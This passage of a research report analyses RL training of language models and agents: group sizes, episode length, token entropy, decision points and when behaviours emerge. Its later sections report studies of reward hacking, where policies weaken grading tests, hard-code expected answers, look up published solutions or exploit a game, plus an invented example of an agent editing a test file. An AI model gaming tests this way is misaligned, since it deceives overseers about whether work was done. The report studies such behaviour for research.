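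Another reason for caution is the earlier result that, for a fixed total number of episodes, larger groups don't find a rare strategy more often. Larger groups can still help the policy keep the strategies it finds. In the same paper, training with small groups tended to improve performance on some problems and leave others unsolved, while larger groups spread progress more evenly for the same number of episodes. A rare solution may survive better when updates on other problems interfere with it less, so larger groups may help the policy retain solutions as well as find them.

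### Counting episodes or tokens

Cheng and colleagues measure compute in episodes, so their main results can't show whether extra tokens are better used to lengthen an attempt or to make another one. When they measured compute in tokens instead, the curve for the best group size was almost the same, but only because average response length stayed nearly constant. The conversion therefore multiplied every budget by about the same number, which only rescaled the compute axis.

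The best group size rose slightly less steeply with tokens than with episodes, because models trained with the most compute tended to write longer responses. The difference would be much larger in a run like R1-Zero's, where average length grew many times over. Under the earlier square-root rule, a hundredfold increase in tokens gives only ten times as many episodes. A developer who mistook the increase in tokens for an increase in episodes would choose a group size suited to ten times as many episodes as the run has (own arithmetic).

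### Why other results look different

Khatri and colleagues found that group size, the number of episodes per problem, hardly mattered. They tried groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32, adjusting the number of problems to keep the batch at 768 episodes. The fitted ceilings ranged from 58.5% to 61.0% and did not rise steadily with group size. The largest difference slightly exceeds their margin of error, but the best result came from groups of 16.

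The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Both support using more episodes per update when there is enough compute, and they differ mainly on how to divide those episodes among problems. In the main comparison by Cheng and colleagues, the number of problems stayed fixed, so larger groups also meant larger batches. With 32 problems, a group of 512 gives 16,384 episodes per update, compared with 256 for a group of 8 (own arithmetic). Khatri's team also saw a higher ceiling when the whole batch grew. Their largest group was 32, far below the hundreds that worked best at high budgets in the other study.

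Cheng and colleagues found clearer effects on easy problems than on hard ones. Changing the number of episodes per problem moved the score by 9.2% on the easy set and 3.1% on the hard set, while changing the number of problems per batch moved it by 1.9% and 2.2%. With the total batch size fixed, using more episodes per problem became steadily more favorable on easy problems as the number of updates increased. On hard problems, the best number of episodes per problem rose and fell. They also cite an earlier study, BroRL, as evidence that more episodes per problem can get a run past a plateau that further updates alone did not overcome.

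The effect of group size looks much larger in the app-using agent. When Pu and colleagues reduced the group from 32 episodes per task to 8, the average success rate fell 16.4 points, from 79.5% to 63.1%. They estimate a standard error of about half a point from random variation in testing. However, they trained each version once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

The small-group run also trained on only a quarter of the episodes, about 65,000 instead of 259,000 (own arithmetic), so some of the drop may reflect less training. It ended with an average training reward of 0.931, compared with 0.997 for the full run, so it had learned its own training tasks less completely. Pu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call an equal-compute comparison the most important open check on their central claim. They suggest giving the small-group run four times as many tasks per batch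 or four times as many steps.

Episode count isn't the only thing that matters. In another experiment with the same recipe, the researchers split each batch into two updates while keeping the number of episodes almost unchanged. The success rate fell by 17.4 points, slightly more than when they removed three-quarters of the episodes, and the policy's entropy collapsed. The extra updates came with smaller batches and slightly outdated episodes, which may have outweighed the help that more updates should in theory give a rare strategy. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

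Group size also affects which tasks are useful. With groups of 32, removing the hardest tasks from training lowered the success rate by 6 points. This supports the researchers' suspicion that hard tasks seemed harmful in other studies because the groups were too small.

### A direct trade at a fixed batch size

Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, come closest to a direct trade between episode length and number of episodes, although they trained simulated robots, not language models. Their method, a form of Q-learning, uses stored experience to train a network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Standard Q-learning adjusts each estimate using the estimate one step later, so errors can build up over a long task. Their version also compares estimates many steps apart. It raises the estimate at the start of a stretch of experience if the rewards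 recorded along that stretch, plus the estimated value at its end, add up to more. It makes a corresponding correction when a later estimate looks too high.

In one experiment, the researchers fixed each batch at 1,024 steps of experience and divided it into segments of different lengths. A batch could hold 128 segments of 8 steps or 64 segments of 16 (own arithmetic). The best length varied by task, and on some tasks long segments made performance worse. In a second experiment, they kept the number of segments fixed and made each one longer, so the batch grew. Success improved with length in every case they tested.

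Abraham and colleagues infer that length itself wasn't the problem in the first experiment. With longer segments, each batch held fewer of them and so contained a narrower range of behaviour, which matches the earlier point about correlated choices. But the second experiment used more data per update, so it doesn't show that longer segments are the best use of a fixed budget.

How much the agent gained from longer segments also depended on the algorithm. On the longest tasks, where a simulated humanoid must cross a giant maze, the new method with 64-step segments succeeded in 75.7% of attempts. An older method that also looked 64 steps ahead succeeded in 6.1%, and did better when it looked only 4 steps ahead. The older method assumes the agent will keep acting as it did in the stored segment, so it undervalues a good action that was followed by bad ones. GRPO has a related problem when it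 gives every action in an episode the same advantage, including the good choices in a failed attempt.

The setting differs from language-model RL in two ways. The lengths are those of segments drawn from stored experience, so changing them doesn't directly change how long the robot acts or how many new attempts it makes. Every step in a segment also provides information for training, whereas a typical language-model episode provides one reward at the end. The result is therefore useful evidence about how to divide a batch for learning, but much weaker evidence about how to divide a budget for finding new behaviour.

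### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares runs that use the same number of tokens but differ in average episode length, while also directly measuring new strategies. The 14,000-token and 32,000-token runs come close to matching on tokens, because their curves can be compared at equal GPU-hours. But their limits don't show how the tokens were divided between episodes, and pass rates don't show whether the policies found different strategies.

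A suitable experiment could give two copies of the same model the same tasks. One copy would make ten separate attempts at each task. The other would have one episode ten times as long, in which it could try repeatedly and remember its earlier failures. If each run used 5 billion generated tokens, the first might have a million episodes of 5,000 tokens and the second 100,000 episodes of 50,000. With 1,000 updates in each run, the first would have 1,000 episodes per batch and the second 100, and every update would use the same number of generated tokens (own arithmetic). The researchers would need to check actual episode lengths throughout, because the second copy might stop early. They would also need to report total compute, because attention makes tokens in long contexts take more compute.

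Researchers could measure novelty by designing tasks in which several unusual but harmless strategies succeed, and estimating how often the model uses each one before training. During training, they would record when each strategy first appeared, how many episodes contained it, whether it earned a reward, and how common it had become by the end.

The three models of discovery predict different results for this experiment. If the policy chooses its strategy once, at the start of an episode, the strategy should appear ten times as often in the million short episodes as in the long ones. If the strategy can begin at any decision point, it should appear equally often in both runs. If the strategy needs two unrelated, unlikely choices in the same episode, it should appear about ten times as often in the long episodes (own arithmetic, assuming decision points grow in proportion to tokens). Strong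 correlation between choices would move the last two results towards the first.

The experiment would need either many repeated runs or strategies common enough to appear dozens of times in a run. If a strategy appears three times per run on average, and its appearances are independent, about one run in twenty would miss it completely (own arithmetic). Common strategies are easier to study, but extending the result to much rarer ones would still require knowing where in an episode the unlikely choices occur.

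## Measurements of decision points inside episodes

Researchers have looked for decision points in an episode in two main ways. Some measure how uncertain the policy is about each token. Others restart an episode many times from the same point and check whether the outcome changes. Both methods identify only a minority of the tokens in a long chain of thought as decision points, but they often pick out different tokens.

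### Token entropy

The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy, which Khatri and colleagues tracked in their runs. If token *j* has probability *p_j*, the token entropy is

**H = −Σ p_j ln p_j**

For two positions with two possible continuations each (own arithmetic):

- 99% and 1%: *H* = −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.06 nats
- 60% and 40%: *H* = −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.67 nats

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this measure. It calculated the entropy at more than a million token positions in Qwen3-8B's answers to AIME questions. At just over half of these positions, entropy was below 0.01, which means the model gave its most likely token a probability above 99.8% (own arithmetic). At 20% of positions, entropy was above 0.672, which is about the entropy of a 60/40 split between two tokens.

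The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often begin a new step in the reasoning. Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. The researchers called the high-entropy tokens forking tokens and tested whether the name fit by changing the sampling temperature at those positions only. Lowering the temperature, which makes the model more predictable, hurt its scores much more at those positions than at all the others.

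The researchers chose the 20% threshold. In any text, a fifth of the tokens lie above the 80th percentile of entropy, even if the text contains no meaningful choices. A batch of 10,000-token episodes will therefore average 2,000 "forking" tokens per episode, however many real choices the episodes contain.

### Training on the most uncertain tokens

The researchers then trained three Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. For each model, one run learned from every token and another only from the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. The scores below are percentages, and the averages cover six mathematics benchmarks. The changes in length are this report's own calculations.

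| Model | Average, all tokens | Average, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | +37% |
| 14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 | +61% |
| 32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 56.7 | +24% |

Training on only 20% of the tokens did not harm the smallest model's performance and improved that of the larger ones. The biggest gain was 11 points on AIME 2025, or about three more of its 30 questions (own arithmetic). The 8B model did much worse when trained only on the other 80% of tokens.

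Wang, Yu and colleagues think the method works by encouraging exploration, since average entropy stayed highest when they trained on about 20% of tokens. But responses also became longer at every model size, which may explain some of the improvement. The exact cut-off mattered little, since the 8B model did about equally well with 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens and the larger models lost only a little at 10%. Training on the forking tokens also worked better on Llama-3.1-8B, but both runs scored so low that the researchers found the result less convincing.

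At least on these mathematics problems, RL training changed the locations of the uncertain positions surprisingly little. After 1,360 steps, the 14B model still shared with the base model about 87% of the 20% of positions where it was most uncertain.

### Which tokens RL changes

Verma compared a model before and after RL on 2,048 tokens from 32 mathematics problems. The highest-entropy half of the tokens accounted for 99.8% of the total change, and the top 5% for about half. This supports the 80/20 study, although the sample is small.

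*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by RL, one with DAPO and one with a more conservative recipe called SimpleRL. On the same text, the base model's predictions were nearly identical to the DAPO model's at more than 83% of positions and to the SimpleRL model's at more than 98%.

The team then had the base model write solutions, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' predictions differed enough. On AIME 2024, changing an average of 38 tokens per response raised the base model's score from 8% to the SimpleRL model's 25%. Matching the DAPO model's score of about 44% took 280 changed tokens, or 7.8% of the response. In the opposite direction, replacing 29 of the SimpleRL model's tokens with the base model's was enough to remove its whole gain.

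These numbers aren't counts of strategic choices either. The score rose gradually as the team allowed more replacements, so no single token was responsible. Many of the replaced tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, yet they affected how the solution continued. At the positions that changed most, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Training therefore seems mostly to have selected among continuations the base model already ranked highly.

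SimpleRL mostly changed the policy at positions where the base model was uncertain, which is consistent with the 80/20 study, while DAPO also changed it at many positions where the base model was confident. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar replacement test. Choosing tokens by how much RL had raised or lowered their log-probability recovered the trained model's accuracy with fewer replacements than choosing them by entropy.

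Many uncertain tokens have little to do with planning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identified planning phrases such as "let's try a different approach" and compared them with the 30% of tokens that had the highest entropy. Most planning tokens were in that set, but fewer than 10% of the tokens in the set were planning tokens. In a 10,000-token episode, that would mean fewer than 300 planning tokens among 3,000 uncertain ones (own arithmetic), and several of them can belong to the same phrase. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also found formula fragments such as "frac" and "sqrt" among the uncertain tokens, alongside words like "maybe" and "wait".

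### Restarting an episode to see what changes

Resampling tests the consequences of a choice more directly. The researcher cuts an episode at some point and lets the model finish it many times. The share of correct answers estimates the probability of success from that point. If this probability changes sharply after one more token or sentence, that token or sentence had a large effect on the outcome.

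Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) used this idea to find "pivotal tokens" for training. Testing every token takes a lot of compute, so the method uses a binary search to find where the success probability changes. It can miss some pivotal tokens because a rise and a fall in probability within the same stretch may cancel out.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled whole sentences. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. Because the model often wrote nearly the same sentence again, they counted only replacements with a clearly different meaning. They measured how much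 the distribution of final answers changed.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. At first it was heading for the wrong answer, 20, because it counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits without dropping the leading zero from the first. In its thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. The model still needed to do the calculations that followed, but this decision made them likely.

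Across the 20 solutions, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had more influence on average than those that recalled facts or did calculations. Planning and doubt sentences made up 29.5% of all sentences, or about 43 per solution (own arithmetic), but the paper doesn't specify how many of these candidates were decisive. The problems may contain more turning points than usual, because the researchers chose ones where the model could easily succeed or fail.

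In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested individual tokens in 1,610 solutions from seven small models. They generated 64 continuations from every token position until success looked out of reach, which used about 4,000 GPU-hours. They called a token a cliff if the success rate fell by more than 10 points plus a margin for sampling error, which in practice meant a fall of at least 18 points.

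The researchers found 709 cliffs in 358 of the solutions. About a third of those 358 solutions still reached the correct answer, often because the model corrected its mistake. The researchers then generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff in incorrect solutions. On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 60% of the time from just before the cliff and 23% from just after.

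The table shows how much the count depends on what researchers measure. The studies used different models and response lengths, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens above the entropy cut-off (Wang, Yu and colleagues) | 20%, by choice |
| Tokens where RL clearly changed the predictions (*Sparse but Critical*) | under 2% to under 17% |
| Replacements needed to match the RL model (*Sparse but Critical*) | 13 to 280 per response |
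| Planning or doubting sentences (Bogdan and colleagues) | about 43 per response |
| Tokens followed by a large drop in success (Ko and colleagues) | 0.44 per response |

The last row leaves out many real choices. It includes only drops, so it omits choices that rescued a solution. Estimates from 64 continuations also can't detect small effects, which can add up to a large one. Most importantly for the exploration dispute, a model could switch from algebra to geometry without changing its chance of success, and a test based on answers would miss that change of strategy.

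### Why uncertainty and consequences can disagree

High entropy can come from a choice that doesn't affect the rest of the episode. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write "so", "thus" or "therefore", and continues in the same way after each. The entropy is 1.10 nats, well above the 80/20 study's cut-off. Suppose that at another position the policy picks one proof method 90% of the time and a different one 10% of the time, which gives an entropy of only 0.33 nats (own arithmetic). Ranking positions by entropy would put the choice between synonyms above the choice of proof method.

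Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate these effects mathematically. They divide the vocabulary into "scaffold" tokens, meaning connecting words and formatting, and everything else, which they call content. If *s* is the probability that the next token is scaffold, then

*H = H(s) + s × H(scaffold) + (1 − s) × H(content)*

The first term is the uncertainty about which kind of token comes next. The other two are the uncertainty within each kind, weighted by that kind's probability. In models trained on mathematics or on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, uncertainty about scaffold was the main reason for 26–41% of the tokens in the top 20% being there.

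The choice of connecting word can affect what follows, because "wait" may lead to a correction where "thus" would have led to a conclusion. In one model, Papamichalis and Ruane found that this choice carried information about the first content token after the connecting word. A count of decision points that excludes all connecting words would therefore miss some real choices.

The evidence for the opposite disagreement, a large effect at a position with almost no entropy, is weaker than it seems. Ko and colleagues report that 47.9% of Qwen3-8B's cliffs occurred where the model gave its chosen token a probability above 99%. But the probability of success before a token is the average of the probabilities of success after each possible token, weighted by how likely the model is to pick it. If the model picks one token at least 99% of the time, writing that token can't lower the true probability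 of success by more than one point. An apparent fall of 18 points is therefore almost certainly sampling error. When the true success rate is 50%, chance alone produces a cliff at about three in every thousand tokens (own arithmetic).

Many of the 709 cliffs are therefore probably false alarms. With a stricter base threshold of 20 points, the researchers found 202, about one per eight solutions (own arithmetic). But the restart test shows that many cliffs are real, especially in the Llama models, where fewer cliffs occurred at near-certain positions.

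A choice at a low-entropy position can have large consequences if the policy almost never takes the alternative. Suppose an agent edits the program 99.99% of the time and the test file 0.01% of the time. The entropy is 0.001 nats, far below that of the typical token in the 80/20 study, and 100 restarts would miss the alternative 99% of the time (own arithmetic). Entropy measurements and restarts are therefore both poor at finding where low-prior strategies begin.

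Training only on uncertain tokens may also have a drawback. If the agent did edit the test file and earned a reward, the trainer would ignore the token where it made that choice. Later tokens in the strategy might still be uncertain enough to be reinforced. None of these studies tested whether this makes the agent less likely to learn rare strategies.

### How the value of later turns changes

The number of turns in an agent episode is a rough measure of its decision points, because some turns are routine, such as opening the only file in a folder, and others contain several choices. Counting each turn as one decision point would give an average of 42.5 per episode in CANOPY's app training.

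According to *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), human annotators replay a phone-operating agent's failed attempts, mark the critical wrong step and supply the right action. These corrections give the model much more specific feedback than a failed episode alone would. The method depends on each failure having one critical step, which may not be the case when an agent fails through a series of small mistakes.

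In *TurnOPD*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how the training signal changes with depth in an episode. They used distillation, in which a student model acts and learns to match a stronger teacher's predictions in the situations the student reaches. The signal at each turn is the disagreement between the two models. The deepest third of turns provided 3.6–4.5% of the total signal in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and 11–13% in a search task.

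Later turns might matter less because early choices have already settled the outcome. *Sparse but Critical* provides some support for this, since the largest changes from RL were on average near the start of a response. But later turns could also seem to matter less because fewer episodes reach them, and because failed agents often get stuck in loops, where both models easily predict the next repetition.

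Zhou and colleagues also show how a long context can hide disagreement. Suppose the context fixes a fraction *λ* of the next-token probability, for example because the agent is copying a name or repeating a format. Then

*measured disagreement ≤ (1 − λ) × disagreement on the rest*

If the context fixes 90%, the measured disagreement is at most a tenth of the disagreement about the remaining 10% (this report's arithmetic). A weak signal late in an episode therefore doesn't prove that the later choices are unimportant.

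The remedy was to stop episodes early when later turns provided little signal, and to gradually give more weight to the later turns that were kept. On ALFWorld, this cut the time for 100 training steps from 4.42 to 1.93 hours and raised the success rate after those steps from 83.0% to 86.3%. Many late turns evidently added too little to distillation to justify the time they took. The result may not carry over to RL with a final reward, where stopping early can prevent an agent from finishing the task and receiving any reward.

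### Branching from a shared start

Tree-structured RL lets a trainer sample some parts of an episode more often than others. The policy works on a task until it reaches a branching point, where the system saves the text so far. The policy then continues several times from that point, and may branch again later. For an agent, the system also has to restore the environment to the same state for each branch. Each complete path from the prompt to an ending gets its own reward, unlike the paths in the Qwen run described earlier, which shared one. When two paths with the same beginning earn different rewards, the difference must have arisen after the branching point, so the trainer has fewer choices to credit or blame.

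Suppose each complete attempt has 10,000 generated tokens. Eight independent episodes take 8 × 10,000 = 80,000 tokens, and eight branches from a shared first half take 5,000 + 8 × 5,000 = 45,000. The table also shows the compute, using the earlier two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on it (own arithmetic, ignoring prompts and attention).

| | Eight separate episodes | Eight branches |
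|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 80,000 | 45,000 |
| Different first halves | 8 | 1 |
| Different second halves | 8 | 8 |
| Rewards | 8 | 8 |
| Operations per parameter, first half trained on eight times | 640,000 | 570,000 |
| Operations per parameter, first half trained on once | 640,000 | 360,000 |

With the full 80,000 generated tokens, the trainer could get 15 complete attempts by branching from one shared first half, instead of eight from separate episodes. If a rare strategy has to start in the first half, the trainer has one chance to find it with branching and eight with separate episodes. If it can start anywhere, both methods sample the same number of decision points per token.

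Branching therefore makes it harder to distinguish longer episodes from more episodes. The tree in the example counts as one episode if we count fresh starts, and eight if we count rewards. *psRL* (Yu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a further complication, step-wise RL, which turns every partial episode, from the start up to a given step, into a separately scored training sample. A 50-step episode could then become 50 samples without the policy generating any more text (own arithmetic).

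The savings also depend on the training software. In tests with several agents, Yu and colleagues found that updating the weights took 19–32% of the time with ordinary episodes and up to 40–58% with branching or step-wise samples. The standard software reprocessed each shared beginning for every sample. Their system reuses that work and raised training throughput by up to 5.2 times.

They also report that step-wise training, with or without branching, reached nearly 1.8 times the final reward of ordinary training for an industrial network agent. Both versions also rewarded individual steps, which could explain much of the gain. The comparison doesn't show that branching helped the agent find new strategies.

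### Counting distinct episodes

To measure variety by meaning, Wang, Xu and colleagues took phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped those with similar meanings and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. They then calculated the entropy of how often the policy used each phrase. In the Qwen models, this "semantic entropy" rose steadily during RL even as token entropy fell. The policy's wording and calculations became more predictable while it used a wider mix of planning phrases.

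Falling token entropy is therefore weak evidence that exploration has stopped. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding higher token entropy made the output longer and more random, but accuracy stagnated. But semantic entropy has a serious limitation for studying rare strategies, because it includes only groups of phrases that are already common in correct solutions. A completely new approach might not register.

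An invented example shows how much the measure matters. A coding agent makes eight attempts to fix a date function that fails a test for leap years:

| Attempts | What the agent does | Tools used |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Writes the leap-year rule as a condition | editor, test runner |
| 3 | Writes the rule as a table of years | editor, test runner |
| 4, 5 | Calls a calendar library | editor, test runner |
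| 6 | Looks up a calendar library, then calls it | search, editor, test runner |
| 7 | Returns the expected answer for the tested year only | editor, test runner |
| 8 | Changes the test to accept the wrong answer | editor, test runner |

Counting by exact text gives eight distinct attempts if the wording differs every time. Clustering detailed descriptions by meaning might give six, one for each row. Counting by solution strategy gives four: writing the rule, using a library, hard-coding the answer and changing the test. Counting by the set of tools gives only two.

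Counting tools misses the most important difference, because the agent uses the same editor to repair the function and to change the test. Recording which files it edits would distinguish attempt 8 from a real repair, but not attempt 7. Counting strategies is closest to what the exploration dispute is about, but someone has to decide how broadly to define a strategy. If attempts 7 and 8 both count as cheating the test, there are three strategies instead of four.

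Longer episodes are also harder to classify, because an agent can try several strategies in one attempt. It might write the rule by hand, see the test fail, switch to a library and finally change the test. Classifying this episode by its final method would record only one of the three strategies. Comparing long and short episodes fairly requires recording every strategy an agent tries, including those it abandons.

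## When new behaviours appeared during training

Some training records show when a particular behaviour first appeared, which can help researchers check whether it depended on the number of episodes, tokens or updates. These three usually increase together, so the few cases where they don't are especially useful.

### Hide-and-seek

In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in rooms with movable boxes and ramps. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the strategies that appeared, with approximate dates:

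| Episodes so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers climb into the shelters using ramps |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away before building |
| 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter |

Every game lasted 240 time steps, so the number of actions rose in proportion to the number of games. Each game began with a preparation period in which the seekers couldn't move, which gave the hiders one good chance to build. Episodes are therefore a natural unit here, although the effect of more games can't be separated from that of more actions.

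The researchers varied the batch size, so their results can distinguish the effect of more episodes from the effect of more updates. With larger batches, the agents needed fewer updates to learn to lock the ramps, but about the same number of episodes. With the smallest batches, they never learned to lock them.

When a strategy appeared also depends on when it became useful. Climbing a ramp into a shelter brings the seekers no reward until the hiders build shelters, so the seekers may have used ramps many times before it helped them. The gap of about 270 million episodes before the last strategy appeared therefore isn't a measure of how rarely the policy sampled it.

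### "Wait" in R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* reports similar data for a language model. DeepSeek-AI counted ten reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", in R1-Zero's responses. Their total rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

When "wait" began to appear, the run had gone through half of the episodes and updates it would reach by step 8,000, but only a little over a quarter of the tokens, because episodes were getting longer. The token figure is this report's own calculation and assumes that episode length rose linearly. A single run isn't enough to tell which of these measures mattered for the appearance of "wait".

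Length also affects the count. By Ord's reading of the published curve, average length rose about 18-fold by step 8,000. If the count is per response, a five- to sevenfold rise means that reflective words became 60–70% less common per token. A word that occurs once in a thousand 500-token responses would occur about 18 times in a thousand 9,000-token responses even if the policy were no more likely to use it at any given token (own arithmetic). Longer episodes could therefore explain some of the occasional use of "wait", though probably not the later spikes, which also overlap with the higher length limit from step 8,200.

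The behaviour wasn't new to the model either. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found similar self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, picked correct answers by hand from 2,048 attempts by other base models at the hardest AIME questions, and found reflection there too. The R1-Zero record is therefore better evidence of when a behaviour became common than of when it first became possible.

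### Reward hacking in single responses

It is easier to tell when reward hacking began if researchers planted the flaw themselves. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using a particular word. The company, which provides tools for RL training, ran the experiment separately for several words. The table shows how long each word took to appear in half of the stories. The last three columns are this report's own calculations, which treat the batch size of 128 as the number of episodes per step.

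| Word | Initial rate | Steps to 50% | Episodes to 50% | Expected uses in first batch | Average gain in log-odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | over 12,800 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 5,760 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 5,632 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 2,304 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 1,408 | 10 | 0.22 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. The two most common words each gained about 0.22 nats per step, even though one was five times as common as the other, and the rarer words gained less. This fits the earlier calculations, in which the spread of common behaviours depends on the number of updates and the spread of rare ones also depends on the number of episodes. Prime Intellect likewise attributes the slow start of rare words to an early search phase.

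The lowest rates are uncertain. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/640, which suggests they come from 640 sampled stories. In that case "Tuesday" appeared once, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9% (own arithmetic). The experiment supports the company's claim that a behaviour can be rare and still take over, but it doesn't test rates near one in a million.

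Competition from the intended task also changed the timing. In another set of runs, the company kept "silver" as the hidden word but varied the difficulty of the visible writing task. "Silver" reached 50% after 38 steps when the visible reward was almost impossible to earn, and after 77 when the model could gradually improve at the visible task. With the same batch size, the second case took about twice as many episodes.

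*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied more realistic exploits in 325 runs that trained two Qwen3 models on programming problems with flawed grading. In most runs, the policy could weaken the tests that graded its program, and in the others it could tailor its answer to a few visible examples. A typical step used 256 episodes of at most 1,536 generated tokens each. *SimHack* defined the onset of hacking as the step at which at least half of the episodes contained it.

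A higher initial hacking rate didn't always lead to an earlier onset. Prime Intellect's comparison kept the model and the writing task the same and changed only the word, so its results conflict with this less than they seem to. Among real exploits, how strongly training reinforces a behaviour can matter more than how common it is at the start. In the runs with visible examples, for instance, obvious hard-coding was much rarer than ordinary incomplete solutions at first, but it eventually dominated.

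The order of the problems strongly affected when hacking began. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose four orderings that seemed likely to delay it. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these than with four ordinary orderings. An episode count alone would not show this difference, since the policy drew on the same set of problems in both cases.

The researchers also found that more episodes per problem can bring onset forward, measured in steps. If doubling the episodes per problem from 16 to 32 moved onset from step 100 to step 60, a run with 16 problems per step would reach onset after 30,720 episodes instead of 25,600 (own arithmetic). Onset would then be earlier in steps but later in episodes. Doubling the episodes should halve the number of steps to onset if discovery were the only limit, and leave it unchanged if updates were. The researchers plan to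 release logs for all 325 runs, which would allow others to check where real runs fall between these extremes.

Runs of the same recipe also differed in when new behaviours appeared. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset of five others, the average error was 23.5%. A single run therefore gives only an approximate onset.

### Exploits in long agent episodes

Evidence from multi-turn tasks is more relevant to the exploration dispute, but it shows much less precisely when new behaviours appeared. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training an agent on software repairs. Its developers had removed the known ways of looking up the published solution, but the agent found many new ones in later stages of RL. They then added a filter to block these. In the run with the filter, the average number of turns per episode rose from 50 to 130.

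Successful hacking doesn't explain those extra turns, because manual inspection showed that the filter had effectively eliminated it. But the extra turns make it hard to tell why new exploits appeared late in unfiltered training, since by then the policy had completed more episodes, was probably acting for longer in each one, and had become more skilled. The report attributes the exploits to growing capability. It doesn't state when they began, how often they first occurred, or whether the agent looked for the solution at once or only after its own repair failed.

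An exploit can also make episodes shorter. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), an agent learned to navigate screens over several turns, but the reward depended mainly on its last output. Early in training, its reward rose quickly while its output became much shorter. This suggests the policy learned to take a shortcut near the start of an episode instead of trying to navigate first. Using fewer tokens per episode would not have slowed the spread of such an exploit, and might have allowed more attempts with the same compute.

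Other exploits are already present when RL begins. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) trained a model to write fast code for graphics processors over several turns. On one set of tasks, about 20% of the model's outputs were hacks at the start. The rate fell to about 3% with a check for hacking in place.

*Maco-RL* (2026) shows how strongly training can favour an exploit once the policy samples it. In one early run, coding agents recovered existing solutions that the developers had left exposed. On one type of task, they did this in 12.33% of all episodes, but in 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward. Episodes with the exploit were therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn a positive reward as those without it (own arithmetic). The developers then removed the exposed solutions they had identified.

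The best evidence that agents can find an exploit partway through an episode comes from testing finished models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row and remember the earlier ones. The game contained a way to find the hidden answer, and three of the five models exploited it in at least some of their 20 trials, often only after winning and losing several games. Once a model had used the exploit, it almost always used it again.

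This supports counting opportunities within an episode, since a model that stopped after one game would have missed many of these finds. Ten separate games might not be equivalent, because the model couldn't learn from its earlier losses. But the results also show that games within an episode are strongly correlated, which limits the value of long episodes. An agent that finds the exploit in its fourth game of ten and uses it in every later one has used it seven times but discovered it only once (own arithmetic), so first uses are more informative than total uses for the exploration dispute.

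### Detectors and missing absences

The measured onset of a behaviour depends on how researchers define it and how much of it they require. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for the first training step at which two signals both reach set thresholds: the gap between the flawed reward and a clean one, and the presence of shortcuts in high-scoring outputs. It repeats this for 12 pairs of thresholds, takes the most common step as the onset and reports the full range.

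The choice of threshold can greatly change the onset date. For the one-in-a-million strategy in the earlier example, a threshold of 1% of episodes would put the onset about 46 updates earlier than a threshold of 50% (own arithmetic). *SimHack* defines onset as hacking in half of all episodes, so its onset date is when hacking became dominant, and the first occurrence may have come much earlier.

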